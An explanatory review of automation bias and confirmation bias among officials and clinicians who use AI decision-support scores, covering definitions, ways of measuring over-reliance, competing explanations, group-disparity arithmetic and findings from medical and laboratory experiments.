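# Automation Bias and Confirmation Bias in Human Use of AI Decision Support

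## What automation bias and confirmation bias are

Courts, welfare offices, police forces and employers use software to score or rank people, and a person should check the result before acting on it. Automation bias and confirmation bias are errors of judgment that can weaken that check. Automation bias is following automated advice instead of checking the evidence, even when other evidence contradicts the advice. Confirmation bias is seeking, noticing or trusting evidence mainly when it supports what one already believes.

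Suppose a caseworker in a welfare office opens the file of a woman who receives housing benefit, and the screen shows a fraud score of 91 out of 100. The file holds payslips that match the income she declared, a valid lease and a letter from her landlord, and nothing in it looks like fraud. The caseworker might stop the payments because of the score, without reading the documents. She might read them all but give most weight to one form that arrived late, because its lateness fits the score. If she already had doubts about this claimant last year, she might take the score as proof that she was right. Or she might conclude that the score is wrong and keep paying.

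### Basic terms

The software in this case is a decision support system, which scores, ranks or recommends while a person makes the formal decision. If the woman did nothing wrong, her score is a false flag, meaning that it marks an innocent or low-risk person as suspect or high-risk. Stopping her benefit would then be a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, another claimant hides a second income and receives a score of 8, so the caseworker never opens the file. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because nobody complains about them.

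Over-reliance is a wider term than automation bias and means accepting wrong advice for any reason. A caseworker may over-rely on a score without particularly trusting it, because there are forty files to clear before lunch or because a manager disapproves of every override (a decision that departs from the system's recommendation). Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. But the distinction matters in practice, because training people to distrust a score will do little for someone who has no time to read the file.

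People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting useful advice because it comes from a machine. Overriding advice is not necessarily a sign of aversion, since the advice may have been bad.

Anchoring is being pulled towards a number or answer seen first. A caseworker who would have put the risk of fraud at 10% might put it at 40% after seeing the score of 91, and believe she had discounted it heavily.

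Model bias, by contrast, is a property of the software. A biased model's errors or scores systematically disadvantage one group, as when claimants born abroad receive higher fraud scores than other claimants with the same records. The person reading the scores may add another bias, selective adherence, which is following advice more often when it matches a stereotype or earlier belief about the person being judged. For example, a caseworker who accepts high scores for foreign-born claimants but questions high scores for everyone else would disadvantage foreign-born claimants even if the scores were fair.

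### Where the two ideas come from

The study of automation bias began with cockpit aids in the 1990s. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted to know whether devices meant to reduce human error might also create new kinds of error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divided these new errors into errors of omission and commission. In one of her experiments, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

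The group without the aid is essential to that result because people miss things even without an aid, and only the additional misses can count as its effect. Skitka noted that commission errors allow no such comparison, since people without the aid receive no wrong instructions to follow. She also distinguished two ways a commission error might arise. People may act before they check the other instruments, or they may check them and then discount what they see. Putting the contrary evidence in front of officials should help if they fail to look, but it will not be enough if they look and discount it.

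Research on confirmation bias is older than research on automation bias. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. The students had to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them each time whether the set obeyed it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, but no set of that kind can reveal that the guess is too narrow. To learn that, the student must try a set that does not fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 50. Only six students announced the right rule without first announcing a wrong one, and they had tried far more sets that did not fit their own guesses than the other students had.

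However, the test a person chooses does not always reveal its purpose. Nickerson's (1998) review of the psychological research, *Confirmation Bias*, describes an early objection to Wason's interpretation. A student who proposes 3, 5, 7 may be trying to support "numbers going up by two" or to rule out "even numbers". Similarly, a caseworker who asks a claimant for one more bank statement may be trying to support one explanation or to rule out another. Wason answered the objection with further analyses and experiments, which indicated that many students did not understand how to test a guess by trying to refute it.

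Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" to mean treating evidence in ways that favour "existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". He adds that the process is usually unwitting. A caseworker with confirmation bias thinks she is weighing the file fairly, unlike a prosecutor who builds a one-sided case on purpose.

### Two ways in which advice and belief meet

Sometimes the belief comes before the advice. The caseworker who has suspected the claimant since last year sees a high score and stops doubting herself. When her suspicion and the score are both wrong, the score reinforces her error. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a study of pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The system removes a reason to look again without changing the person's mind. The same preference for agreement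 also leads people to dismiss correct scores that contradict them.

In other cases the advice comes first and supplies the belief. The caseworker has never heard of the claimant, sees the 91, and begins to read the file as that of a probable fraudster. She checks the evidence, but in a lopsided way. The experiments that Nickerson reviews suggest that people are not neutral about an idea even when it came from somebody else. In several of them, participants were asked to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert, or whether the stranger was an introvert, and they tended to ask questions to which a yes would support the description they had been given. In another, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a test. The group that believed the child came from a well-off family rated her work above her grade level, and the group that believed the opposite rated it below. None of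 these experiments involved a computer, so they make the effect of a fraud score plausible but don't establish it.

A review procedure that has the caseworker write down her own judgment before she sees the score might keep the score from becoming her starting point. But it does not help if her judgment is wrong and the score agrees with it.

Confirmation bias and automation bias can overlap. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that doctors with confirmation bias overvalue evidence for the diagnosis they presume, while doctors with automation bias accept the machine's guidance and stop searching. But a person who looks at contrary evidence and discounts it because of the machine fits both descriptions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that automation bias also overlaps with complacency, the lax monitoring of a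 machine that usually works, and that attention plays the central role in both.

### Three tests with one name

Researchers who report a test of automation bias may have done any of three different things.

The simplest way to measure over-reliance is to give people wrong advice and count how often they agree with it, which can be called the wrong-advice test. Skitka's count of commission errors was a test of this kind, and the method remains common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 13 measured over-reliance as agreement with incorrect advice. The researcher needs only the final decision and the right answer. The drawback is that the count includes people who would have made the same mistake without the advice.

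A reversal test deals with that problem by recording a person's judgment before and after the advice. The researcher then counts negative consultations, cases in which the person changes a correct judgment to a wrong one. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, had 26 British general practitioners answer 20 prescribing problems each, and found negative consultations in 5.2% of the 520 cases. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found about 7% among pathologists. The 2025 study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* also looked for changes to a worse answer after AI feedback.

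Such percentages look small partly because they are percentages of all cases, including those where the advice was right. In Goddard's experiment the advice was wrong in 30% of cases, about 156, and the doctors' first answers were right about half the time. If they were right equally often where the advice was wrong, a negative consultation was possible in about 80 cases, and it happened in about 27, or a third of them. A system can cause negative consultations and still do more good than harm. In this experiment the advice also corrected many errors, and overall accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

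Reversal tests have two weaknesses. The pathologists gave their two estimates at least two weeks apart, and people who judge the same image twice sometimes change their answer even without advice. Recording a first judgment is also a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice, so the test may reduce the error it is meant to count.

In the remaining method, a source test, two groups receive the same advice on the same cases, but one group believes it came from an algorithm and the other believes it came from a human expert. Researchers find automation bias only if people follow the advice more when they think it came from the algorithm. This is the right comparison for an office that wants to replace a human adviser with software. But an official who defers equally to every adviser will show no automation bias on this test, even if a claimant loses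 her benefit as a result.

Where the judgment is a number, researchers often measure how far it moves:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

If a caseworker first puts the risk at 20%, sees a system estimate of 60% and settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that going halfway is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, but people on average go only about 30% of the way. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first judgment, so it leaves out cases in which a system repeats what the person already thought.

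### One set of decisions, different verdicts

The tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Ruth and Karim each review 100 files. For each file, they write down a first judgment, see the system's recommendation and then decide. The recommendation is right for 80 files, and both reviewers judge those files correctly before and after seeing it. It is wrong for the other 20. Each then reviews a comparable set of files in which the same advice comes from a colleague.

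| | Ruth | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a wrong recommendation | 20 | 20 |
| First judgment correct in these files | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendation followed | 15 | 8 |
| Correct judgment changed to a wrong one | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong advice followed when it came from a colleague | 15 | 8 |
| Agreement with the system over all 100 files | 95% | 88% |

Ruth does badly on the wrong-advice test because she ends up agreeing with 15 of 20 wrong recommendations. Yet she has no negative consultations, because she makes all 15 mistakes before seeing the advice, which happens to match them. Karim follows fewer wrong recommendations and makes only eight mistakes, but he makes all eight after seeing the advice. Neither shows any automation bias on the source test.

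Researchers disagree about how to count cases like Ruth's 15 files. Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of right and wrong in the first judgment, the advice and the final decision. When all three are wrong, the traditional approach counts the case as over-reliance. A newer approach leaves it out because one cannot tell whether the person relied on the advice or just happened to agree with it. But leaving these cases out misses false confirmation, which occurs in exactly these cases. Ruth might have caught some of her mistakes on a second look if the system had not agreed with her.

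The last row of the table matters most for real institutions, which often know little more than how frequently their staff agree with a system. Ruth has the higher agreement rate, even though the advice changed none of her decisions. If a system is right nine times out of ten, a careful official would agree with it most of the time without ever looking at its output. A low agreement rate doesn't prove independence either, because people can override a system based on a stereotype.

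To tell how much wrong advice influences people, we need to know how often they would make the same mistake without it. In the 2026 simulation study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the system hid its wrong suggestion, doctors' diagnoses still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). The difference was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a real effect. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a reader might have attributed all 29 matches to the AI. An agency that wants to know how its own system affects decisions needs a similar baseline, either a record of officials' judgments before they see the score or a comparable group of officials who decide without it.

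## Why people over-rely on advice, and how human and model bias combine

A baseline shows how much wrong advice changes decisions, but not why people follow it. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, and each suggests a different remedy. The table applies them to the caseworker who stops a benefit because of a wrong fraud score.

| Explanation | Why she follows the score | What should make her follow it less |
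|---|---|---|
| Saving mental effort | Accepting the score is easier than reading the file | A check that takes less work, or a reward for accuracy |
| Belief in the machine's superiority | She thinks the system judges claimants better than she does | Learning where the system goes wrong |
| Limited attention | Other tasks compete for her attention, so she misses the contrary evidence | Fewer tasks at once |
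| Diffused responsibility | She feels that the system shares the blame | Having to justify the decision herself |
| Motivated reasoning | The score fits what she already believes about people like the claimant | A claimant who does not fit the stereotype |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. Only motivated reasoning makes her mistakes depend on who the claimant is, so it is the most likely to widen a gap between groups.

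### Effort, trust and attention

The effort explanation goes back to the early cockpit research. Skitka and Mosier thought that people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves, because thinking takes effort rather than because they believe computers know best. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call this the cognitive-heuristic account.

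If people over-rely on advice to save effort, they should accept more wrong advice when rejecting it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online participants, who each checked ten carbon dioxide figures from company reports, presented as AI suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong corrected fewer errors than those without this extra step. But a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, although people who are saving effort should try harder for money.

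The choice of participants may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them problems in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find automation bias gave experts tasks from their own field. This fits the effort explanation, but the experts differed from the crowd workers in knowledge as well as motivation. A caseworker with forty files to clear may also put little effort into checking advice, despite her expertise.

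The rival explanation, which Jovchevski and colleagues call the overtrust account, is that people think the machine is more capable than it is. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts did. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, so the task could not have produced them. But they could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have caught more errors because they are more careful people.

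More direct evidence comes from a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Participants studied a stranger's past choices, then decided whether to cooperate with that person. Among those who thought the stranger very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. Other studies comparing AI and human advice have had different results. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) found no greater deference to algorithms than to human advisers among Dutch citizens or civil servants.

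Explaining a system's mistakes to reduce overtrust can backfire, because the explanation can make errors seem like understandable exceptions. In a 2002 experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants trusted the aid more when the researchers also explained why it might err.

Divided attention is a third reason people over-rely on advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A caseworker who answers the phone while she clears files would be at risk even if she was conscientious and had no special faith in the score. But competition between tasks can't be the whole cause, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias among people with only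 one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the effort and overtrust accounts explain different failures, and these failures resemble Skitka's two routes to a commission error. They use "weak automation bias" for cases where a person never looks at the contrary evidence available to her, and "strong automation bias" for cases where she looks at it and follows the advice anyway. A wish to save effort does not easily explain why a caseworker would read the payslips, conclude that the claimant is honest and still follow advice to stop the payments.

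The distinction also affects blame. Jovchevski and colleagues see the weak form as negligence and the strong form as a kind of deference in which the official stops treating her own judgment as authoritative. They exclude errors caused by an impossible workload, because evidence that nobody has time to read is not really accessible.

The evidence is mixed on how common the strong form is. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the tumour-cell study, in which pathologists first made their own estimates. In 67 of 560 cases they switched to a recommendation that contradicted their estimate, and 38 of those changes were for the worse. But in a 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between believing that computers are superior and making commission errors. Their earlier work had found a strong link, but there the contrary information was easy to see. They concluded that belief matters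 most when the evidence is in plain view, while effort and vigilance matter more when people have to search for it. This distinction seems the most useful way to settle the dispute for practical purposes, and an office can start by checking how easily its caseworkers can see the contrary evidence.

### When following advice is rational

Skeptics of strong automation bias argue that the pathologists may have acted sensibly. Someone who is unsure of her own estimate and knows the system has a good record has reason to change her mind, even if she turns out to be wrong in that case.

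A calculation supports the objection. Suppose a caseworker is right in 70% of files and the system in 85%, each file needs a yes-or-no decision, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 36 files out of 100, and the system is right in 25.5 of these and the caseworker in 10.5. If she knows nothing else about the files, she should follow the system whenever they disagree. If she does, her accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, but a researcher will record negative consultations in 10.5% of her cases, more than among the pathologists.

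Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive if it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, regardless of how confident the user feels. That is reasonable, but showing that trust was excessive requires counting the right switches as well as the wrong ones. The pathologists made 29 right switches and 38 wrong ones, so following the system did not help on average in that experiment, at least by number of cases.

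Their other reply is more convincing. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy. The system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few people who live on short-term work, but he follows the rating because the system has usually been right. He should not rely on its average record here, because he has a specific reason to doubt it about this kind of applicant. Similarly, a caseworker who holds payslips that the fraud model never used should not assume that the model is as reliable for that file as it is on average.

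### Responsibility and motivated reasoning

People may also follow advice because it relieves them of responsibility. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls this effect a moral buffer because the computer puts psychological distance between a person and the consequences of her actions. Cummings compares it to social loafing, the tendency to take less responsibility for a task in a group than alone, and suggests that people may treat the computer as another member of the group. Her main examples are weapons systems, but a caseworker who tells a claimant that "the system flagged you" may be using the computer as a similar buffer.

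The moral buffer explanation implies that people will rely less on wrong advice if they have to answer for the result. Skitka and her colleagues tested this in flight simulations. Participants who had to justify their performance made fewer omission and commission errors and did better overall. This does not prove that a moral buffer caused the original errors, since people who expect to be questioned may also try harder.

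In real workplaces, how much officials rely on advice depends heavily on what they have to answer for. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risks of a decision. American doctors who prescribe opioids to patients whom the NarxCare system scores as being at high risk of misuse may attract attention as overprescribers. Stricter accountability will probably increase over-reliance if managers question only the decisions that override the advice.

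Motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that suits one's beliefs or identity, explains why a caseworker would accept high scores for foreign-born claimants but question them for others. None of the explanations above does. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that public officials treat even unambiguous performance figures this way, and argue that officials would treat algorithmic advice the same way. Motivated reasoning therefore predicts selective adherence instead of deference by default.

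Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suggest that an algorithm could make selective adherence worse than a human adviser would. A prejudiced official who acts on a colleague's hunch may worry about how it looks. A score seems neutral, so it could "give permission" to act on the prejudice, and the moral buffer would weaken any remaining sense of responsibility. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, separate from the simpler claim that people prefer advice that fits their stereotypes, whoever gives it.

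### Why rare errors are hard to catch

As decision support systems improve, human reviewers have fewer errors to find, but each remaining error becomes harder to catch. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, notes that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log may not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Caseworkers can likewise tick a box to confirm that they have read a file without having taken it in.

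People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people who label data for AI systems. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Pooling several people's judgments reduced the misses in almost every other condition, but not in this one, because most individual judgments of the targets were wrong. For example, if three reviewers each independently catch 40% of errors, a majority vote will catch only about 35%. Letting any one of the three stop a decision would catch 78%, but would also lead to more unnecessary objections.

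Even a perfectly attentive caseworker has less reason to check a system the more accurate it is. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes. If one recommendation in five is wrong, she finds an error every 100 minutes of checking on average, but if one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes her more than 33 hours.

A more accurate system can leave the public better off even when reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If 20 recommendations in 100 are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of them, eight errors get through. If the system improves until one in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch only 10% of those, fewer than one gets through, almost entirely because the system makes fewer errors. Bainbridge also points out the difficulty of asking operators to judge whether automation is working properly when employers installed it because it does the job better than the operators do.

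The error rate depends on which files a caseworker reviews. If 100 of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and a system flags 80 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 honest claimants (495 people), about 86% of its flags are false. Among the 9,425 claimants it does not flag, only 20, or about 0.2%, are fraudsters. The rarity of errors therefore explains why caseworkers miss unflagged fraud (omission errors) much better than why they accept false flags (commission errors). If they accept most flags, the reason is probably not complacency from long experience with a reliable system. They may never find out which flags were false, because a claimant who loses a benefit and does not appeal looks the same in the records as a guilty one.

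### How reviewers change the gap between groups

To see how a biased model and a fallible reviewer combine, let f be the share of innocent people in a group whom the system flags, and c the share of those false flags that the reviewer catches. If reviewers never act without a flag, then

share of innocent people who suffer a wrongful decision = f(1 − c)

Suppose the system flags 10% of innocent people in group A and 5% in group B. Without a reviewer, group A suffers twice as many wrongful decisions per innocent person. Three kinds of review lead to quite different results:

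| False flags caught in A | False flags caught in B | Wrongful decisions in A | Wrongful decisions in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 2 |
| 30% | 60% | 7% | 2% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 2% | 2% | 1 |

If reviewers catch half of the false flags in each group, they spare half of the people whom the system wrongly flagged, and the gap between the groups' false-flag rates falls from 5 percentage points to 2.5. But one group's rate is still twice the other's. Reviewers who treat all flags alike leave this ratio unchanged unless they catch every false flag.

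Over-reliance that affects all claimants equally does not change the ratio either. If a heavier workload cut the catch rate from 50% to 20% in both groups, wrongful decisions would rise to 8% in group A and 4% in the other group. The gap would grow to 4 points, but group A's rate would still be twice as high.

Selective adherence can produce the figures in the middle row. Reviewers believe the flags that fit their stereotype of group A and check the rest more carefully, so their bias multiplies the model's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite studies of risk scores in criminal courts that found similar patterns. The same figures can also arise without prejudice. If people in group A more often have foreign payslips or several part-time jobs, their innocence takes longer to verify, and a hurried reviewer will catch fewer of their false flags.

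For outcomes to be equal in this example, reviewers must miss false flags in group A at half the rate they miss them in group B, as in the last row (20% and 40%). An office could achieve this by giving more time to the kinds of flag that are most often wrong. It would need to know f for each group, which requires finding out what happened to people the system wrongly flagged.

The formula leaves out the fraud that reviewers miss and the sanctions that some officials impose without a flag. A reviewer who rejects every flag has a catch rate of 100% but finds no fraud. If officials wrongly sanctioned 2% of the unflagged innocent people in group A, the group's rate would rise by 1.8 percentage points, from the 5% in the top row to 6.8%.

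### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer can also go wrong by giving weight to both the score and the file. Suppose that 10% of claimants like this one commit fraud, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 9. The score is high enough to multiply the odds by 4, which makes them 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The caseworker reviewing the claim then finds a note about an unexplained change of address. She estimates that such notes are three times as common among fraudsters as among honest claimants, so she multiplies the odds by 3. This makes them 12 to 9, a probability of about 57%, and she concludes that the claimant is probably guilty.

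The developers had already included changes of address in the model, so the note helped produce the high score. Her arithmetic would be right if the note were new evidence, but because it isn't, the right answer is still 31%. She cannot tell this from the file, because the note looks the same whether or not the model used it, so she needs a list of what went into the score.

Recording her own judgment first does not solve the problem. After reading the note, she would write down 25%, since the odds are 3 to 9. The score would then raise her estimate to 57%, as before, when it should raise it only to 31%.

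Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a doctor who does not realise that an AI recommendation already takes key test results into account. They show that people who make this mistake can decide worse with informative advice than without it, which cannot happen to someone who combines the evidence correctly. Advice does harm when misusing it worsens decisions more than its new information improves them.

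Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when double counting shared evidence can make a person less accurate. Let λ be the share of the system's evidence that the person already has, and β the weight she gives the system, where 1 is full weight. If she ignores the overlap completely, a weak system can make her less accurate once λ exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is one half at full weight and three quarters at half weight, so a little distrust helps protect her from double counting.

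The loss of accuracy can be small. Consider a caseworker who is right 80% of the time alone and gives full weight to a system that is right 66% of the time and shares three quarters of its evidence with her. By their formula, her accuracy drops only to about 79.5%. But the formula assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand. When guilt is uncommon and the office acts once the estimated probability of guilt reaches 50%, as it might in the example above, double counting can push the estimate for an innocent claimant past that threshold.

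Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists mistakenly treated AI predictions as independent of their own information and also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, the AI did not improve their performance. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them share it.

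People can give AI advice too little weight on average and still over-rely on it in particular cases. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Giving it the right weight would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 more points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama. Urging office staff to trust their software more might therefore improve their overall accuracy while also leading them to accept more of its false flags.

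Double counting can also widen the gap between groups even when the reviewer isn't prejudiced. Suppose the office has checked foreign-born claimants' addresses more often, so more of their files contain a note. Two innocent claimants, one foreign-born and one not, receive the same score from the model, but for different reasons. The caseworker puts the claimant without a note at 31% and continues the payments, but puts the claimant with the note at 57% and stops the payments.

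## Laboratory and clinical experiments on following advice

Researchers who plant errors in advice can count how often people follow the wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did this in their flight experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). The aid failed to announce some events and sometimes recommended actions that the gauges showed to be wrong. The students followed about two-thirds of these wrong recommendations.

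The experiment could not show whether the students who followed the aid had looked at the gauges. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated control task to examine this question. An aid diagnosed faults in a technical system, and participants could check each diagnosis by opening other displays. The researchers recorded which displays participants opened.

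Some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis after an incomplete check. Others opened all the information they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong and still accepted it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people in this second group noticed the contradiction and discounted it, while others looked at the displays without taking in the information.

A person who looks at the evidence without taking it in does not fit neatly into either weak or strong automation bias, because she has neither skipped the evidence nor overruled her own judgment. An office also cannot identify such cases from its computer logs, which can show whether a caseworker opened the payslips but not whether she realised that they contradicted the fraud score.

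### Wrong advice in medicine

Much of the evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed the research and pooled results from experiments on clinical decision support. Wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so if doctors would have got 40 of 100 cases wrong without advice, wrong advice would raise that to about 50. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the review also found negative consultations, in which someone changes a correct decision to a wrong one after receiving advice, in 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the study.

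The rate of about 7% among pathologists in the 2026 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues falls within that range. Each of the 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they judged half of the images under time pressure. Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the pathologists rely more on the AI, and their answers were further from the truth when it misled them. An agency that counts only reversed decisions would miss this kind of harm. For example, a caseworker in a hurry might be no more likely to accept a wrong estimate of an overpayment, but might accept a larger error.

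The AI's number influenced the pathologists' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did. Pathologists with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is therefore poor evidence that she reached it independently.

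The pathologists did better overall with the AI than without it, and the AI offset some of the harm time pressure had done when they worked alone. But they all worked alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

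| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to these errors. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Offices often introduce software similarly, with a demonstration in which everything works.

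The gap between the table's columns combines two effects, the loss of a correct suggestion's help and the influence of a wrong suggestion, so the table does not show how many errors the suggestions caused. To separate these effects, researchers need radiologists to read the same images without any suggestion.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* that compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not. The study used 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it marked something harmless. Where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) than those using it. These were omission errors like those in the flight experiment, made by specialists in their own field. The equivalent in a benefits office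 would be a caseworker who finds less fraud among unflagged claimants than she would have without the system.

*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract, adds measurements of where mammogram readers looked. The readers also performed worse when the AI missed something. When the AI wrongly marked a case as suspicious, they looked at each point for an average of 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds without the AI. The difference is statistically significant but too small to show much about how carefully they looked.

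### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, unlike a system that only marks a spot on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such arguments make automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

A randomised trial has shown that wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received error-free recommendations with doctors who received recommendations containing planted errors. All of them could ignore the model. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% with error-free advice and about 73% with flawed advice.

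The comparison group in this trial received good advice rather than none, so the result has the same ambiguity as the mammogram table. If the doctors would have scored 75% on their own, good advice added ten points and flawed advice took away two. If they would have scored 85% on their own, good advice added nothing and flawed advice accounts for the whole difference between the groups. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know which of these is closer to the truth. A hospital that already owns it can use the result as it stands, because it shows how much doctors' scores could fall if the advice got worse.

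Other research includes the missing baseline of unaided accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved accuracy and incorrect advice pushed it below the unaided level.

### Ignoring good advice

An experiment that gives people only wrong advice can make them look more gullible than they are. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies, covering MRI scans, electrocardiograms, X-rays and endoscopy. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's influence on decision quality differed greatly between studies and was strongest for X-rays.

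In the MRI study, the main problem was that clinicians rejected correct advice, the reverse of automation bias. Campagner and colleagues measured "self-anchoring", which compares the odds that a clinician keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds that she corrects it because of the advice. A value of 1 means the two are equally common, and the MRI study had a value of 6.94. Clinicians would produce roughly this value if they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 12 of every 100 cases and corrected one because of the advice in two. Urging these clinicians to be more sceptical of the AI would probably make their decisions worse.

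Doctors may also fail to benefit from a language model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have distrusted it (algorithm aversion) or asked it poor questions, but the scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

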